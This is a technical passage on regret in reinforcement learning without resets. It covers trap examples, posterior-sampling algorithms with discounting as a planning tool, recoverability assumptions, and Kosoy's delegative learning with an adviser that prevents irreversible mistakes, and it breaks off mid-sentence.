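*Q-learning with Logarithmic Regret* (2020) gives a formula that shows how much a single fatal mistake can add to regret. The gap of an action is the value lost by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. The difference V*(x_t) − V_t equals the expected sum of all gaps from step t onwards, discounted back to step t. In heaven and hell, the only gap is the 99 points for the wrong action in s_0. A mistake counts in full in the difference at its own step, and with weights γ, γ² and so on in the differences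 at earlier steps. These weights add up to less than 1/(1 − γ), so one mistake adds at most 1/(1 − γ)² to visited-state regret. For γ = 0.99 this is 10,000 points, however long the mistake's effects last.

### Growth in T and growth in the horizon

With γ fixed, regret can grow sublinearly in T without a connectedness assumption. If the agent lacks data about part of the environment but keeps going there, it collects the missing data and its errors shrink. If it can no longer get there, that part no longer affects the value of the states it visits, so it adds nothing to the regret. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* presents this as an advantage of comparing the agent with an optimal policy along the agent's own path. The paper's algorithm has γ-regret that is almost independent of T in deterministic environments, including the heaven and hell example.

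Start-state regret does not depend on a time horizon T. An agent learns well when the distant future matters if its regret grows more slowly than the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) as that horizon increases. Equivalently, its normalized regret should approach zero as γ approaches 1. In heaven and hell, where a mistake is permanent, normalized regret is γ/2, which approaches 1/2, so regret grows in proportion to the horizon.

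The following table compares this with the version in which an agent in hell can return to s_0 with probability 1/100 per try.

| γ | Regret without exit | Normalized | Regret with exit | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 0.495 | 25.1 | 0.251 |
| 0.999 | 499.5 | 0.4995 | 45.9 | 0.046 |
| 0.9999 | 4,999.5 | 0.49995 | 50.0 | 0.005 |

With the exit, the expected loss levels off at about 50 points, as it did without discounting. A bound on start-state regret that is sublinear in 1/(1 − γ) therefore needs either an assumption that limits how much reward is lost in recovering from a mistake, or outside help such as the adviser in Kosoy's theorem.

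### A safe action and a risky one

In the heaven-and-hell example, no algorithm can do better than posterior sampling. A small change to the example separates the loss that no algorithm can avoid from the loss that posterior sampling adds. Suppose the agent can choose a safe action or a risky one. The safe action gives a reward of 0.9, leaves the agent in the same state and reveals nothing about the environment. The risky action permanently fixes the reward at either 1 or 0 per step, starting immediately. The true environment determines which reward the agent gets, and the two are equally likely under the prior.

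An agent that knew the environment would take the risky action if it was good and the safe one otherwise. Its normalized value would be

½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.95.

Without this knowledge, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average, so the Bayes-optimal policy always takes the safe action and earns 0.9. Its regret is 0.05 on average, and no policy has a lower average.

PSRL draws the environment with the good risky action half of the time. If it draws the other one, it plays safe until the next draw, and since the safe action reveals nothing, the odds are then the same as before. On average, it plays safe for only one resampling interval before it takes the risk. If the interval has a fixed length, its share of the total discount weight shrinks to nothing as γ approaches 1. The normalized value then approaches 0.5, and the regret approaches

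0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45.

With an interval of 20 steps, the regret is 0.39 for γ = 0.99 and 0.44 for γ = 0.999, and it approaches 0.45 as γ approaches 1. Only 0.05 of that limit is due to the agent's ignorance, and the remaining 0.40 is due to how posterior sampling handles that ignorance.

Longer intervals between draws reduce the regret but do not eliminate it. If the agent keeps each model for 1/(1 − γ) steps, its regret approaches about 0.30 as γ approaches 1. If it draws only one model, it still takes the risk with probability 1/2 at the start, and its regret is 0.25. An optimistic algorithm takes the risk at the first step, so its regret is 0.45 for every γ.

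Visited-state regret reverses the ranking of the two policies. If the risky action is good, the Bayes-optimal policy incurs 10 points of regret at every step for γ = 0.99, because it can expect 90 points when 100 are available. Averaged over the two environments, its visited-state regret after T steps is 5T, or 50,000 after 10,000 steps. PSRL with 20-step intervals accumulates about 755 points however long the run lasts, because it soon takes the risky action and incurs no regret afterwards. Any algorithm with sublinear visited-state regret in both environments must eventually try the risky action. Kosoy makes the more general point that algorithms designed to achieve sublinear regret of this kind in broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

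Posterior sampling can also explore too much when all mistakes are reversible. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) describes a bandit with one familiar action that gives a reward slightly below 1 and many unfamiliar actions, of which exactly one gives 1 and the rest give 0. With 100 unfamiliar actions, a familiar reward of 0.995 and γ = 0.99, the Bayes-optimal policy keeps taking the familiar action and loses half a point in 100 steps. Posterior sampling tries the unfamiliar actions one after another and loses about 50 points before it finds the best one. The loss then stops growing, so normalized regret vanishes as γ approaches 1, whereas in the safe-or-risky example the loss grows with the horizon.

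### Recoverability in general environments

Leike and colleagues identify a condition under which the damage from earlier mistakes fades. In the environments they study, the next observation and reward may depend on the entire history, so there may be no state the agent can observe. The agent assigns positive prior probability to each environment in a countable list. It keeps each sampled environment until all but a small fraction of the remaining discount weight has passed, and this fraction shrinks towards zero during the run.

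Their first theorem shows, without any assumption about traps, that the expected difference between V* and V_t approaches zero in every environment on the list. Both values are now averaged over the remaining discount weight and lie between 0 and 1. As with visited-state regret, the comparison starts from the agent's own history. In the safe-or-risky example, posterior sampling meets this standard in both environments, but the Bayes-optimal policy fails it if the risky action is good. Leike and colleagues warn that the standard gives the agent no incentive to avoid traps and even requires it to explore them, because they might contain hidden rewards.

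To bound the total undiscounted regret over T steps, they add the recoverability assumption. Let E_π[V*_t] be the optimal value still available at step t, averaged over the histories that policy π produces. An environment is recoverable if

max over policies π of | E_opt[V*_t] − E_π[V*_t] | → 0 as t grows,

where "opt" stands for the optimal policy. In other words, an agent that has followed the worst possible policy up to step t and then switches to the optimal one should lose almost nothing, once t is large, compared with having acted optimally from the start.

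The proof uses this condition to connect the two kinds of comparison. For an agent that follows π,

E_opt[V*_t] − E_π[V_t] = ( E_opt[V*_t] − E_π[V*_t] ) + E_π[ V*_t − V_t ].

The difference in parentheses is the lasting damage from earlier mistakes, and the last term is the agent's shortfall from its present position. The first vanishes by assumption and the second by the first theorem, so regret is sublinear in T. In the heaven and hell example, the last term is zero from the second step on, but the damage after a wrong choice stays at 1 forever.

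The theorem also requires that the discount weights be positive and never increase over time, and that the effective horizon at step t grow more slowly than t. If the horizon grew in proportion to t, a single exploratory policy could repeatedly take up a constant fraction of the run.

Ordinary discounting with a fixed γ satisfies all three conditions, but it makes recoverability very hard to achieve. Since the horizon never grows, the environment would have to let the agent recover faster and faster. For example, in the version of hell with the slow exit and γ = 0.99, an agent in hell can obtain a normalized value of 0.49, compared with 1 for an agent in heaven. The difference is the same after a million steps as after ten, so the environment isn't recoverable, even though the agent can always get out.

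A slowly growing horizon solves this problem. Leike and colleagues suggest weights of e^(−√t)/√t. At step 10,000, the next 608 steps then carry 95% of the remaining weight, and at step one million, the next 6,000 steps do. With γ = 0.99, it is always the next 299 steps. With the growing horizon, the value lost by being in hell with the slow exit falls from about 0.34 at step 10,000 to about 0.05 at step one million. For any discounting whose horizon grows without limit, every weakly communicating environment with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the agent observes its state only partially.

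When recoverability fails, even the optimal discounted policy can have linear undiscounted regret. An example is the agent in an earlier section that settled for 0.2 per step with γ = 0.95. If its horizon kept growing, it would eventually start trying to move.

The result of Leike and colleagues holds in each environment on the list, not only on average over the prior. It shows that regret divided by T approaches zero but gives no rate, so convergence may be very slow. The proof also relies on the true environment having positive prior probability, so it doesn't cover continuous priors such as the Dirichlet.

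## Discounting as a planning tool in environments without resets

An agent can plan with a discount factor even if its designer values late rewards as much as early ones. The discount factor γ is then a setting of the algorithm, and the quantity to keep small is again the average-reward regret, averaged over the prior. Xu, Dong and Van Roy (2024), in *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments*, first posted in 2022, use γ in this way to decide both how far ahead the agent plans and how often it changes its mind. Their algorithm, continuing PSRL (CPSRL), repeats three operations at every step:

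1. With probability 1 − γ, replace the current model with a new draw from the posterior. At the first step, always draw one.
2. Take the action that maximizes expected γ-discounted reward in the current model.
3. Update the posterior.

This is the same coin toss that made an episodic problem match a discounted one exactly, but here it determines when the agent resamples its model, while the environment continues from its current state.

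### What the agent earns between draws

Let L be the number of steps from one draw to the next. The agent is still using the same model i steps after drawing it if i tosses in a row have told it to continue, so

P(L > i) = γ^i,

and L averages 1/(1 − γ). The coin ignores what happens in the environment. The expected undiscounted reward between two draws is therefore

E[ r_0 + … + r_{L−1} ] = Σ P(L > i) E[ r_i ] = Σ γ^i E[ r_i ],

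where r_i is the reward i steps after the draw, if the agent keeps following the policy. The last sum is the policy's γ-discounted value. Suppose, for instance, that γ = 0.99 and a policy earns a single reward of 1, on its 50th step. The agent is still following the policy at that point with probability 0.99^49 ≈ 0.61, which is also the discounted value of the reward.

Because the length L_k of interval k is independent of the data, the mistake in the proof for Lazy PSRL does not arise here. The expectation of L_k ( λ(M*) − λ(M_k) ) factors into E[L_k] times E[λ(M*) − λ(M_k) | history], and the second factor is zero by the posterior sampling lemma. In the ten-state ring example with γ = 0.99, the interval averages 100 steps in both environments, and the error is zero instead of 2.25.

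The proof for CPSRL applies the lemma to the optimal discounted value V*_γ(s_k), where s_k is the state in which the agent makes its k-th draw. The history determines s_k, and V*_γ(s_k) is already the expected reward of a whole interval, so the proof doesn't have to multiply it by the interval's length. TSDE needed a cap on the length of each episode to reach the same step. *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning (2024)*, which extends posterior sampling to problems with constraints, keeps TSDE's cap and describes it as believed to be necessary in the Bayesian setting. That belief is too strong, since CPSRL has no cap.

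### Reward averaging time

To get from discounted values back to average reward, one needs to know how quickly a policy's average settles down. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, define the reward averaging time τ_π of a policy π as the smallest number for which

| E[ r_1 + … + r_n ] − n λ_π | ≤ τ_π

for every number of steps n and every history from which the policy might take over. Here λ_π is the policy's long-run average reward. If a policy walks around a ring of ten states and earns 1 on each lap, its average is 0.1 and its total is never more than 0.9 away from 0.1n. Then τ_π = 0.9, and an average over 1,000 steps is accurate to within 0.0009 from any starting point.

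Dong and colleagues describe the averaging time of an optimal policy as essentially equivalent to the span. In heaven and hell with the slow exit, both are 101.

They also state, without proof, the lemma that connects discounted value with average reward:

| V_γ(π, s) − λ_π / (1 − γ) | ≤ τ_π.

The coin toss gives a short proof because V_γ(π, s) is the expected total reward over a random number L of steps. For each fixed length n, the expected total is within τ_π of nλ_π. L is independent of the rewards and has mean 1/(1 − γ), so averaging over L shows that V_γ(π, s) is within τ_π of λ_π/(1 − γ).

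The error in the lemma stays bounded as the horizon grows. With the slow exit, λ is 1 in every state, so λ/(1 − γ) is 100 for γ = 0.99, but an optimal agent in hell has an expected discounted return of about 49, a difference of 51. For γ = 0.999 the figures are 1,000 and 908, a difference of 92. The difference approaches 101 as γ approaches 1.

### The two theorems

The first theorem of Xu and colleagues bounds the discounted value that the agent gives up at its draws. Write μ_k for the policy it adopts at the k-th draw. The sum to bound is

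G = E[ Σ ( V*_γ(s_k) − V_γ(μ_k, s_k) ) ],

taken over all draws in the first T steps, with both values computed in the true environment. If τ bounds the averaging times in every environment the prior allows, G is of order τS√(AT), up to logarithms, plus a correction proportional to SA/(1 − γ).

As in the episodic proof, the posterior sampling lemma reduces each difference in G, on average, to the gap between the value that M_k promises for μ_k and the value μ_k delivers. If the agent knows the rewards, this gap is a discounted sum of one-step errors

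γ Σ [ P_k(s′ | s, a) − P*(s′ | s, a) ] V_k(s′),

where V_k is the optimal discounted value in M_k and the sum runs over the next states s′. The coin toss turns the discounted sum back into a plain sum over the steps between draws, so each error counts once for each visit.

The size of an error depends on how much V_k differs between states. A crude limit on this difference is 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible discounted value. But by the lemma, every value of V_k is within τ of the same number, so any two differ by at most 2τ. With the confidence sets of the episodic proof, the errors add up to about τS√(AT).

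The correction arises because the agent can't react to new data between draws. For about 1/(1 − γ) steps before the next draw, it may repeatedly visit a state-action pair it has rarely tried. Across all SA pairs, there can be on the order of SA/(1 − γ) such visits, each adding at most 2τ to the regret.

The second theorem bounds average-reward regret, and it follows from the first in a few lines. Over the interval that begins with draw k, the expected regret is

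λ*/(1 − γ) − V_γ(μ_k, s_k) = [ λ*/(1 − γ) − V*_γ(s_k) ] + [ V*_γ(s_k) − V_γ(μ_k, s_k) ],

with λ* = λ(M*). The lemma limits the difference λ*/(1 − γ) − V*_γ(s_k) to τ, and the remaining difference is what G adds up. The expected number of draws in T steps is at most (1 − γ)T + 1. The run may end in the middle of an interval, but leaving out the unplayed steps can raise the regret by at most another τ. Hence

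Bayesian regret ≤ (1 − γ) τ T + 2τ + G.

The bound contains two terms that depend on γ in opposite ways. The discounting term (1 − γ)τT favors a long horizon, and the correction of order τSA/(1 − γ) favors a short one. They are equal when

1/(1 − γ) = √( T / (SA) ).

Each is then τ√(SAT), which is no larger than the leading term of G, so the regret is of order τS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors. For S = 6, A = 2 and T = 10⁶, the effective horizon is √(10⁶/12) ≈ 289, so γ ≈ 0.9965. The agent draws about 3,464 models, and the discounting term is about 3,464τ.

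This choice of γ doesn't depend on τ, which the agent is unlikely to know. By contrast, in the related problem of computing a good policy from a given number of samples, *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) reports that an earlier algorithm needed the span to choose γ, and that in the worst case one can't estimate the span even to within a constant factor.

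### Why γ has to grow with T

If γ stays fixed, (1 − γ)τT is linear in T. This isn't merely a weakness of the proof, since the agent that settled for 0.2 per step with γ = 0.95 already knew its environment. Trying for the better state, which pays 1 per step and takes 100 attempts on average to reach, is worthwhile only if

0.01γ / (1 − 0.99γ) > 0.2,

which requires γ > 0.9615, or an effective horizon of more than 26 steps.

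A fixed γ can cause regret even when the agent plans far enough ahead. In the example with two rooms of equal average reward, the agent loses half a point each time it walks to the other room. If each new draw favors the other room with probability 1/2, the agent loses a quarter of a point per draw on average. Over a million steps, the loss is 2,500 points for γ = 0.99 and 866 for an effective horizon of 289. If the run is a hundred times as long, the loss grows a hundredfold with a fixed γ, but only tenfold if the horizon grows like √T.

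An agent that doesn't know T in advance can raise γ on a schedule. Xu and colleagues use a doubling schedule for this. One divides the run into phases, each twice as long as the one before, and sets γ for the length of the current phase. If the regret in a phase of length n is at most c√n, the phases together contribute at most

c ( √1 + √2 + √4 + … ) ≤ 3.42 c √T,

so the agent pays a constant factor for its ignorance of T. It keeps its data when γ changes.

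Dong and colleagues instead let the horizon grow at every step, in proportion to t^(1/5). Ignoring constants, the horizon is only about 16 at step one million. It grows slowly so that the agent competes first with policies it can evaluate quickly and only later with those that take longer. Their algorithm is an optimistic form of Q-learning for environments that need not be MDPs, and its regret grows like T^(4/5) even when its summary of the history is good enough to predict optimal values exactly.

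### Where the proof excludes traps

The theorem for CPSRL requires every environment possible under the prior to have no traps and an averaging time of at most τ. As with TSDE, independent Dirichlet priors do not provide this common bound. The proof uses the requirement at two points, and the heaven and hell example shows what goes wrong at each without it.

One is the step from average reward to discounted value. For an agent in hell, V*_γ is 0, but λ* is still 1 because the benchmark is the best average from s_0. The difference λ*/(1 − γ) − V*_γ(s_k) is therefore 1/(1 − γ) instead of at most τ. The agent incurs this difference at each of about (1 − γ)T draws, for a total of about T. It ends up in hell half the time, so the expected total is the familiar T/2.

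The other is the limit on V_k. In every sampled model, heaven is worth 1/(1 − γ) and hell nothing, so 1/(1 − γ) has to replace 2τ in the bound on the one-step errors. The first theorem survives this change if γ is fixed, with a rate of S√(AT)/(1 − γ). G compares the agent with the optimal policy only from the states in which it draws, so like visited-state regret it can be sublinear in T in spite of traps. But choosing 1/(1 − γ) = √(T/(SA)) turns this rate into

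√( T/(SA) ) × S√(AT) = √S × T,

which is worse than the trivial bound.

Replacing τ with the span B would simplify the requirement without weakening it much. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* notes that in a weakly communicating MDP, optimal discounted values differ between states by at most twice the span. An argument like the lemma's also shows that V*_γ is within B of λ/(1 − γ). The proof uses τ only to get these two kinds of bound, so it would be enough to assume a bound on the span of every model, as TSDE's theorem does.

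Dong and colleagues write that their agent achieves some competence in any environment, but their bounds guarantee nothing in heaven and hell, where the agent can be trapped. The bounds compare the agent with policies whose averaging time is finite. In heaven and hell, any policy averages a reward of 1 if it takes over in heaven and 0 if it takes over in hell, so no single λ_π fits both histories, and every policy has an infinite averaging time.

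### Drawing on a fixed schedule

A resampling schedule fixed in advance is as independent of the data as one decided by coin tosses. *Posterior Sampling for Large Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Theocharous, Wen and colleagues, 2017) presents DS-PSRL, which draws a new model at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and maximizes average reward in each one. It needs only about log2 T draws. *Informed Posterior Sampling* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) uses intervals that each last one step longer than the previous one, which amounts to TSDE without its visit counts. For T = 10⁶, S = 6 and A = 2, the schedules compare as follows.

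| Algorithm | When it redraws | Number of draws | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSDE | at the cap, or when a visit count doubles | at most 21,900 | about 1,400 |
| CPSRL | with probability 1/289 per step | 3,464 on average | about 2,500 on average |
| DS-PSRL | at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 20 | about 476,000 |
| Tang and colleagues | after 1, 2, 3, … further steps | 1,414 | 1,413 |

Frequent draws and long intervals both increase regret, as with fixed-length episodes. Tang and colleagues prove a bound that depends on the schedule only through the number of draws and the longest interval. In general, the best compromise is to make both of order √T.

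DS-PSRL has very few draws and extremely long intervals, so it needs a further assumption. Suppose that an agent has a familiar job that pays 1/2 per step, and an unfamiliar one that pays 1 with prior probability 1/10 and otherwise nothing. It can change jobs freely, and one step in the unfamiliar job reveals the pay. While it stays in the familiar job it learns nothing, so each draw favors the unfamiliar job with probability 1/10. If that job is good, the agent may stay away from it for ever longer intervals. If the job is bad, the agent may be stuck in it until the next draw. Over 2^20 − 1 steps, about a million, the Bayesian regret is

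- about 14,300 for DS-PSRL,
- about 260 for CPSRL with an effective horizon of 289,
- about 9 for the schedule of Tang and colleagues.

For DS-PSRL, the regret in this example grows like T^0.85, although nothing in it is irreversible.

Theocharous and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that the posterior concentrates. They assume that the environment depends on a single number θ, and that the expected squared difference between the true and sampled θ, multiplied by the number of steps so far, stays below C′ log T. They also assume that changing θ changes the transition probabilities by at most C times as much. The regret is then of order BC√(C′T), up to logarithmic factors, with no dependence on the number of states.

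According to the paper, earlier work showed that the concentration assumption holds in finite MDPs, but the two-job example contradicts this. One can write the example as a finite MDP with known rewards, in which the unfamiliar job leads to a well-paid state if θ = 1 and an unpaid one if θ = 0. The product that should stay below C′ log T then grows by a factor of 1.8 with every draw. The assumption is safer where every action is informative, as in the paper's recommendation problem, where the user's response to any recommendation reveals something about how readily the user follows recommendations.

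The theorem of Tang and colleagues has no such assumption, but it requires communicating environments with a common bound B on the span. They impose these conditions because a single decision could otherwise irreversibly affect the total reward. The theorem still holds if some models violate the conditions, provided their total prior probability is zero. For intervals of 1, 2, 3, … steps, the regret bound is of order BSA√T, up to logarithms, which is √A times the bound for TSDE.

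Their agent starts with a record of an imperfect expert's behavior, and the bound shrinks as this record becomes more informative. Let ε be the probability that the first sampled policy isn't the optimal one. With S = 6, A = 2 and T = 10⁶, the full bound is about 851,000B for ε = 1, which is close to useless, and about 11,300B for ε = 0.001. If optimal actions are clearly better than the others and the expert is competent enough, ε falls exponentially with the length of the record.

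In experiments on a RiverSwim chain of 25 states, a simplified algorithm with a fixed interval of 100 steps lost 38,600 points without a record of an expert's steps and 108 with five recorded steps per state-action pair. It still lost 33,500 when it used the same record only as data about transitions and ignored what the expert's choices implied.

### Later uses of the idea

Optimistic algorithms can set γ much closer to 1. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, from 2026, sets γ = 1 − 1/T, which reduces the discounting term (1 − γ)BT to B. For T = 10^6, the effective horizon is a million steps, compared with 289 for CPSRL. The algorithm can use this γ because it limits the span of its value estimates directly and updates them as data come in, regardless of γ. With the same γ, CPSRL would redraw only about once on average after the first step.

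Planning with discounting achieves a regret rate of √(BSAT), up to logarithms, after about B²S³A steps, even when the algorithm doesn't know B. For B = 10, S = 6 and A = 2, that is 43,200 steps, ignoring constants. According to the paper, the only earlier efficient algorithm with this rate needed B¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰ steps, or about 10⁴⁷ in this example. In the same year, Goo and Hong achieved the best possible rate for posterior sampling, but only for episodic problems.

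*A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) extends the optimistic approach to environments described by features. It too restricts the span of the value function, on the grounds that learning without resets requires assuming that the agent can recover from a bad state.

*Concurrent Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) applies CPSRL's random intervals to a team of N agents that share their data. Each agent adds Gaussian noise to past rewards and fits a value function to the result, which imitates a draw from the posterior with less computation than sampling a model. The regret bounds hold in the worst case, and the regret per agent falls as 1/√N. As in CPSRL, γ appears in the algorithm but not in the definition of regret.

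### Tests on RiverSwim

Xu and colleagues tested CPSRL on two versions of RiverSwim. In the tabular version, the agent knows which of a few states it is in, so it can also run TSDE and DS-PSRL. DS-PSRL didn't outperform TSDE there, although it had in experiments by Theocharous and colleagues.

The earlier experiments were designed to favor commitment. In one, two candidate models were identical at the left end of the river but had opposite optimal policies there. An agent had to swim right for a while before it could tell them apart, and agents that redrew at short intervals went back and forth. With simpler models that differed everywhere, agents learned quickly under every schedule. The advantage of long intervals therefore depends on how far the agent has to travel for informative data. In the example of the two jobs, one step is enough, so long intervals only make performance worse.

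In the other version, the agent sees the river as pixels. CPSRL resamples by coin toss, so it doesn't need the separate count that TSDE's rule would require for every action in every possible image. Xu and colleagues report that their method remains effective in such high-dimensional state spaces, where the traditional algorithms fail. The result supports the resampling rule but can't be explained by the regret bound, which grows in proportion to S. When there are more possible images than time steps, the recommended horizon √(T/(SA)) also falls below 1, which makes no sense for a horizon, so one has to choose γ in some other way.

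## Posterior sampling with an adviser in environments with traps

Every theorem so far that bounds posterior sampling's regret from the first step of a run without resets assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Kosoy drops this assumption and instead lets the agent delegate single actions to an adviser. If the adviser meets two conditions, start-state discounted regret grows more slowly than the effective horizon, even when there are traps.

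### What the adviser has to do

At each step, the agent either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the adviser chooses the action and the agent observes it. The action has the same effect as if the agent had taken it, and delegating itself does not reduce the reward. The agent knows the reward function, which depends only on the state.

Let V(s, γ) be the highest normalized discounted value available from state s, and let V⁰(s) be its limit as γ approaches 1. An action destroys long-run value if it lowers V⁰ on average. The adviser has to satisfy two conditions in every state:

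1. It never takes an action that destroys long-run value.
2. With probability above ε, it takes a particular action that is optimal for all γ close enough to 1.

Kosoy calls such an adviser ε-sane. In the heaven-and-hell example, the first condition leaves the adviser no choice in s_0, because V⁰ is 1 in heaven and 0 in hell. Once the agent is in either of those states, the adviser can do anything. If hell has the slow exit, V⁰ is 1 there too, so the condition allows the adviser to enter hell.

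The second condition requires very little skill from the adviser. In the earlier example of two levers, one always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. Neither is a trap, so an adviser that pulls them at random is ε-sane for any ε below 1/2. An agent that always delegated to this adviser would get half the available reward, however long it played. To do better, it has to learn from its own experience which lever gives the reward.

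*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier post by the same author, introduced these conditions and contrasted them with a previous version of the method, which required the adviser's most likely action to be the optimal one.

### Sampling a hypothesis and checking it

The agent starts with a list of N equally likely hypotheses. Each one is a pair, consisting of transition probabilities for the environment and a policy for the adviser. The agent therefore has beliefs about what the adviser would do in each state, and it uses them to judge which actions are safe. With H for the length of an interval and η for a small probability, the algorithm is as follows:

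1. At the start of each interval of H steps, draw a hypothesis from the current beliefs and adopt a policy that is optimal for it.
2. At each step, look up the action that this policy prescribes. If the adviser might take this action under every remaining hypothesis, take it. If some remaining hypothesis gives it probability zero, delegate.
3. Update the beliefs on the new state and, after a delegation, on the adviser's action.
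4. Discard every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below η.

If the agent discards the sampled hypothesis partway through an interval, then for the rest of that interval it takes any action that passes the test in step 2, and delegates when no action passes.

The test works because the adviser never destroys long-run value. As long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, the real adviser might take any action that passes, so such an action can't lead into a trap. The agent doesn't need to know what the trap is or how the adviser recognizes it.

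In heaven and hell, the agent has two hypotheses. Under the first, action 1 leads to heaven and the adviser always takes action 1 in s_0. Under the second, action 2 leads to heaven and the adviser always takes action 2 in s_0. Suppose the agent draws the first hypothesis. It would then take action 1, but the adviser never takes that action under the second hypothesis, so the agent delegates. The adviser's action reveals which hypothesis is true and puts the agent in heaven. The regret is zero after a single delegation, compared with a normalized regret of γ/2 for every algorithm without an adviser.

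The safe-or-risky example shows what discarding does. In that example, plain posterior sampling soon takes the risky action, which permanently fixes its reward at 1 or 0. Suppose the adviser never takes the risky action if it is bad, and takes it one time in three if it is good. Whenever the agent samples the hypothesis that the risky action is good, it has to delegate to the adviser instead of taking that action itself.

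If the risky action is bad, the adviser keeps playing safe. With η = 0.025, the agent discards the favorable hypothesis after ten delegations and plays safe from then on, without losing any reward. If the risky action is good, the adviser usually takes it within a few steps. But with probability (2/3)^10 ≈ 0.017, the adviser plays safe ten times in a row, and the agent discards the true hypothesis and loses 0.1 reward per step forever. Averaged over both environments, normalized regret approaches about 0.0009 as γ approaches 1, compared with 0.45 for plain posterior sampling and at least 0.05 for any policy without an adviser.

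### The theorem and its four terms

Let ρ be a measure of the cost of recoverable mistakes, defined below. Kosoy proves that the normalized regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, is at most a constant C times

ηN + ρ/H + √( (1 − γ) H ln N / η ) + (1 − γ) H (ln N / η²) (1/ε + A).

The term ηN accounts for the risk of discarding the true hypothesis. Whenever the agent discards any hypothesis, the probability that the true one is below the threshold is at most η. The agent can discard at most N − 1 hypotheses, and normalized regret can't exceed 1.

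The posterior sampling lemma requires the exact posterior, but discarding hypotheses makes the agent's beliefs differ from it. The proof therefore first analyzes an imaginary agent that receives a signal identifying the true hypothesis whenever that hypothesis's probability falls below η. For this agent, discarding is an ordinary Bayesian update on the absence of the signal. The two agents behave identically unless the signal appears, and ηN also bounds the resulting difference in regret.

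The term ρ/H accounts for the regret from changing policies. In the imaginary setting, neither the agent nor the adviser ever lowers V⁰, so its average at the end of an interval is the same as at the start of the run. Earlier mistakes therefore do no lasting damage in the limit, which is why the theorem can cover regret from the first step. Only the difference between V(s, γ) and V⁰(s) remains, and ρ bounds it.

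For one hypothesis, the quantity is the largest value over all states s of

| dV(s, γ′) / dγ′ |, for γ′ between γ and 1,

and ρ is its average over the N hypotheses. By the mean value theorem, V(s, γ) is within (1 − γ) times this slope of V⁰(s). Ending an interval in a bad but recoverable state therefore costs at most 2(1 − γ) times the slope. About 1/((1 − γ)H) intervals carry most of the discount weight, and multiplying the two gives 2ρ/H.

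Kosoy describes the slope as closely related to the span, and heaven and hell shows both the similarity and the difference. With the slow exit, V(s_0, γ) = γ has slope 1, while

V(hell, γ) = 0.01 γ² / (1 − 0.99γ)

has slope 101 at γ = 1. This equals the span. Without the exit, V(hell, γ) is 0 for every γ, so its slope is zero. The largest slope is then the 1 from s_0, although the span is infinite. The slope compares each state with its own long-run value and so leaves out permanent losses, which the adviser prevents.

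The square-root term is the regret from learning through rewards, and its proof follows the one for discounted bandits, with intervals in place of steps. Every remaining hypothesis has probability at least η, so an agent that often loses reward by drawing the wrong one must be learning quickly. The squared loss per interval is at most 1/(2η) times the information gained. Since the total information is at most ln N, the entropy of the prior, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the square root.

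### How much one delegation reveals

The last term depends on the number of delegations, which is limited because each one is informative. If the agent would take action a but has to delegate, then the adviser chooses a with probability above ε under the sampled hypothesis and with probability zero under some other hypothesis. Both hypotheses have a weight of at least η in the agent's beliefs.

Now let p be the agent's overall probability that the adviser will choose a. If p is small, the sampled hypothesis disagrees with this forecast, and if p is large, the other one does. The expected information is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each hypothesis's forecast and the overall one, so it is at least η times the greater of the two disagreements. With ε = 1/4, the least informative case is p ≈ 0.095, where both divergences are about 0.100. In general, each delegation of this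 kind yields at least

η ln( 1 + ε (1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1) ),

which is roughly ηε/e for small ε.

The agent also delegates when it has discarded the sampled hypothesis and no action passes the test. In this case, at least one of the A actions has an overall probability of 1/A or more, but some remaining hypothesis rules it out. This is why A appears next to 1/ε in the theorem.

Since the agent can't learn more than ln N in total, the expected number of delegations is at most of order (ln N/η)(1/ε + A). With two hypotheses, ε = 1/4 and η = 0.025, it is at most

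0.693 / (0.025 × 0.100) ≈ 277,

however long the run lasts, provided the agent doesn't discard the true hypothesis. In heaven and hell it is 1, because the adviser's first action provides all of the ln 2.

An interval with a delegation can lose at most (1 − γ)H, its share of the discount weight. The theorem has an additional factor of 1/η because the proof compares the agent with one that has drawn the true hypothesis for the current interval. The real agent draws that hypothesis with probability at least η, so the comparison agent is at most 1/η times as likely to delegate as the real agent.

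### The rate and the size of the constant

The agent's designer can choose η and H. A small η makes it less likely that the agent discards the truth, but increases the number of delegations. As with earlier resampling schedules, H trades the cost of changing policies against that of unlucky draws. Setting η = (1 − γ)^x and H = (1 − γ)^(−y) turns the four terms, apart from constants, into powers of 1 − γ with exponents

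x, y, (1 − x − y)/2 and 1 − 2x − y.

The smallest of the four exponents determines the rate, and it is maximized at x = y = 1/4, where all four equal 1/4. Normalized regret therefore falls like (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the discounted reward lost over the whole run grows like the effective horizon to the power 3/4. Cutting normalized regret tenfold requires a horizon 10,000 times as long, compared with 100 times in a bandit, where discounted regret grows like the square root of the horizon.

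With these choices, Kosoy obtains a bound for each environment on the list:

normalized regret < C [ N⁶ ln N (1/ε + A) (ρ + 1) (1 − γ) ]^(1/4),

if γ is close enough to 1. The average over the prior has N² in place of N⁶. Multiplying the average by N gives the guarantee for a single environment, as in the earlier argument that divides by the prior probability, and this contributes the remaining N⁴ inside the fourth root.

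Heaven and hell has N = 2, A = 2 and ρ = 1. If the adviser acts at random once it is in heaven or hell, we can take ε = 1/4. The factor in front of 1 − γ is then

64 × 0.693 × 6 × 2 ≈ 532.

The proof doesn't specify C. With C = 1, the bound guarantees a normalized regret of 0.1 only when

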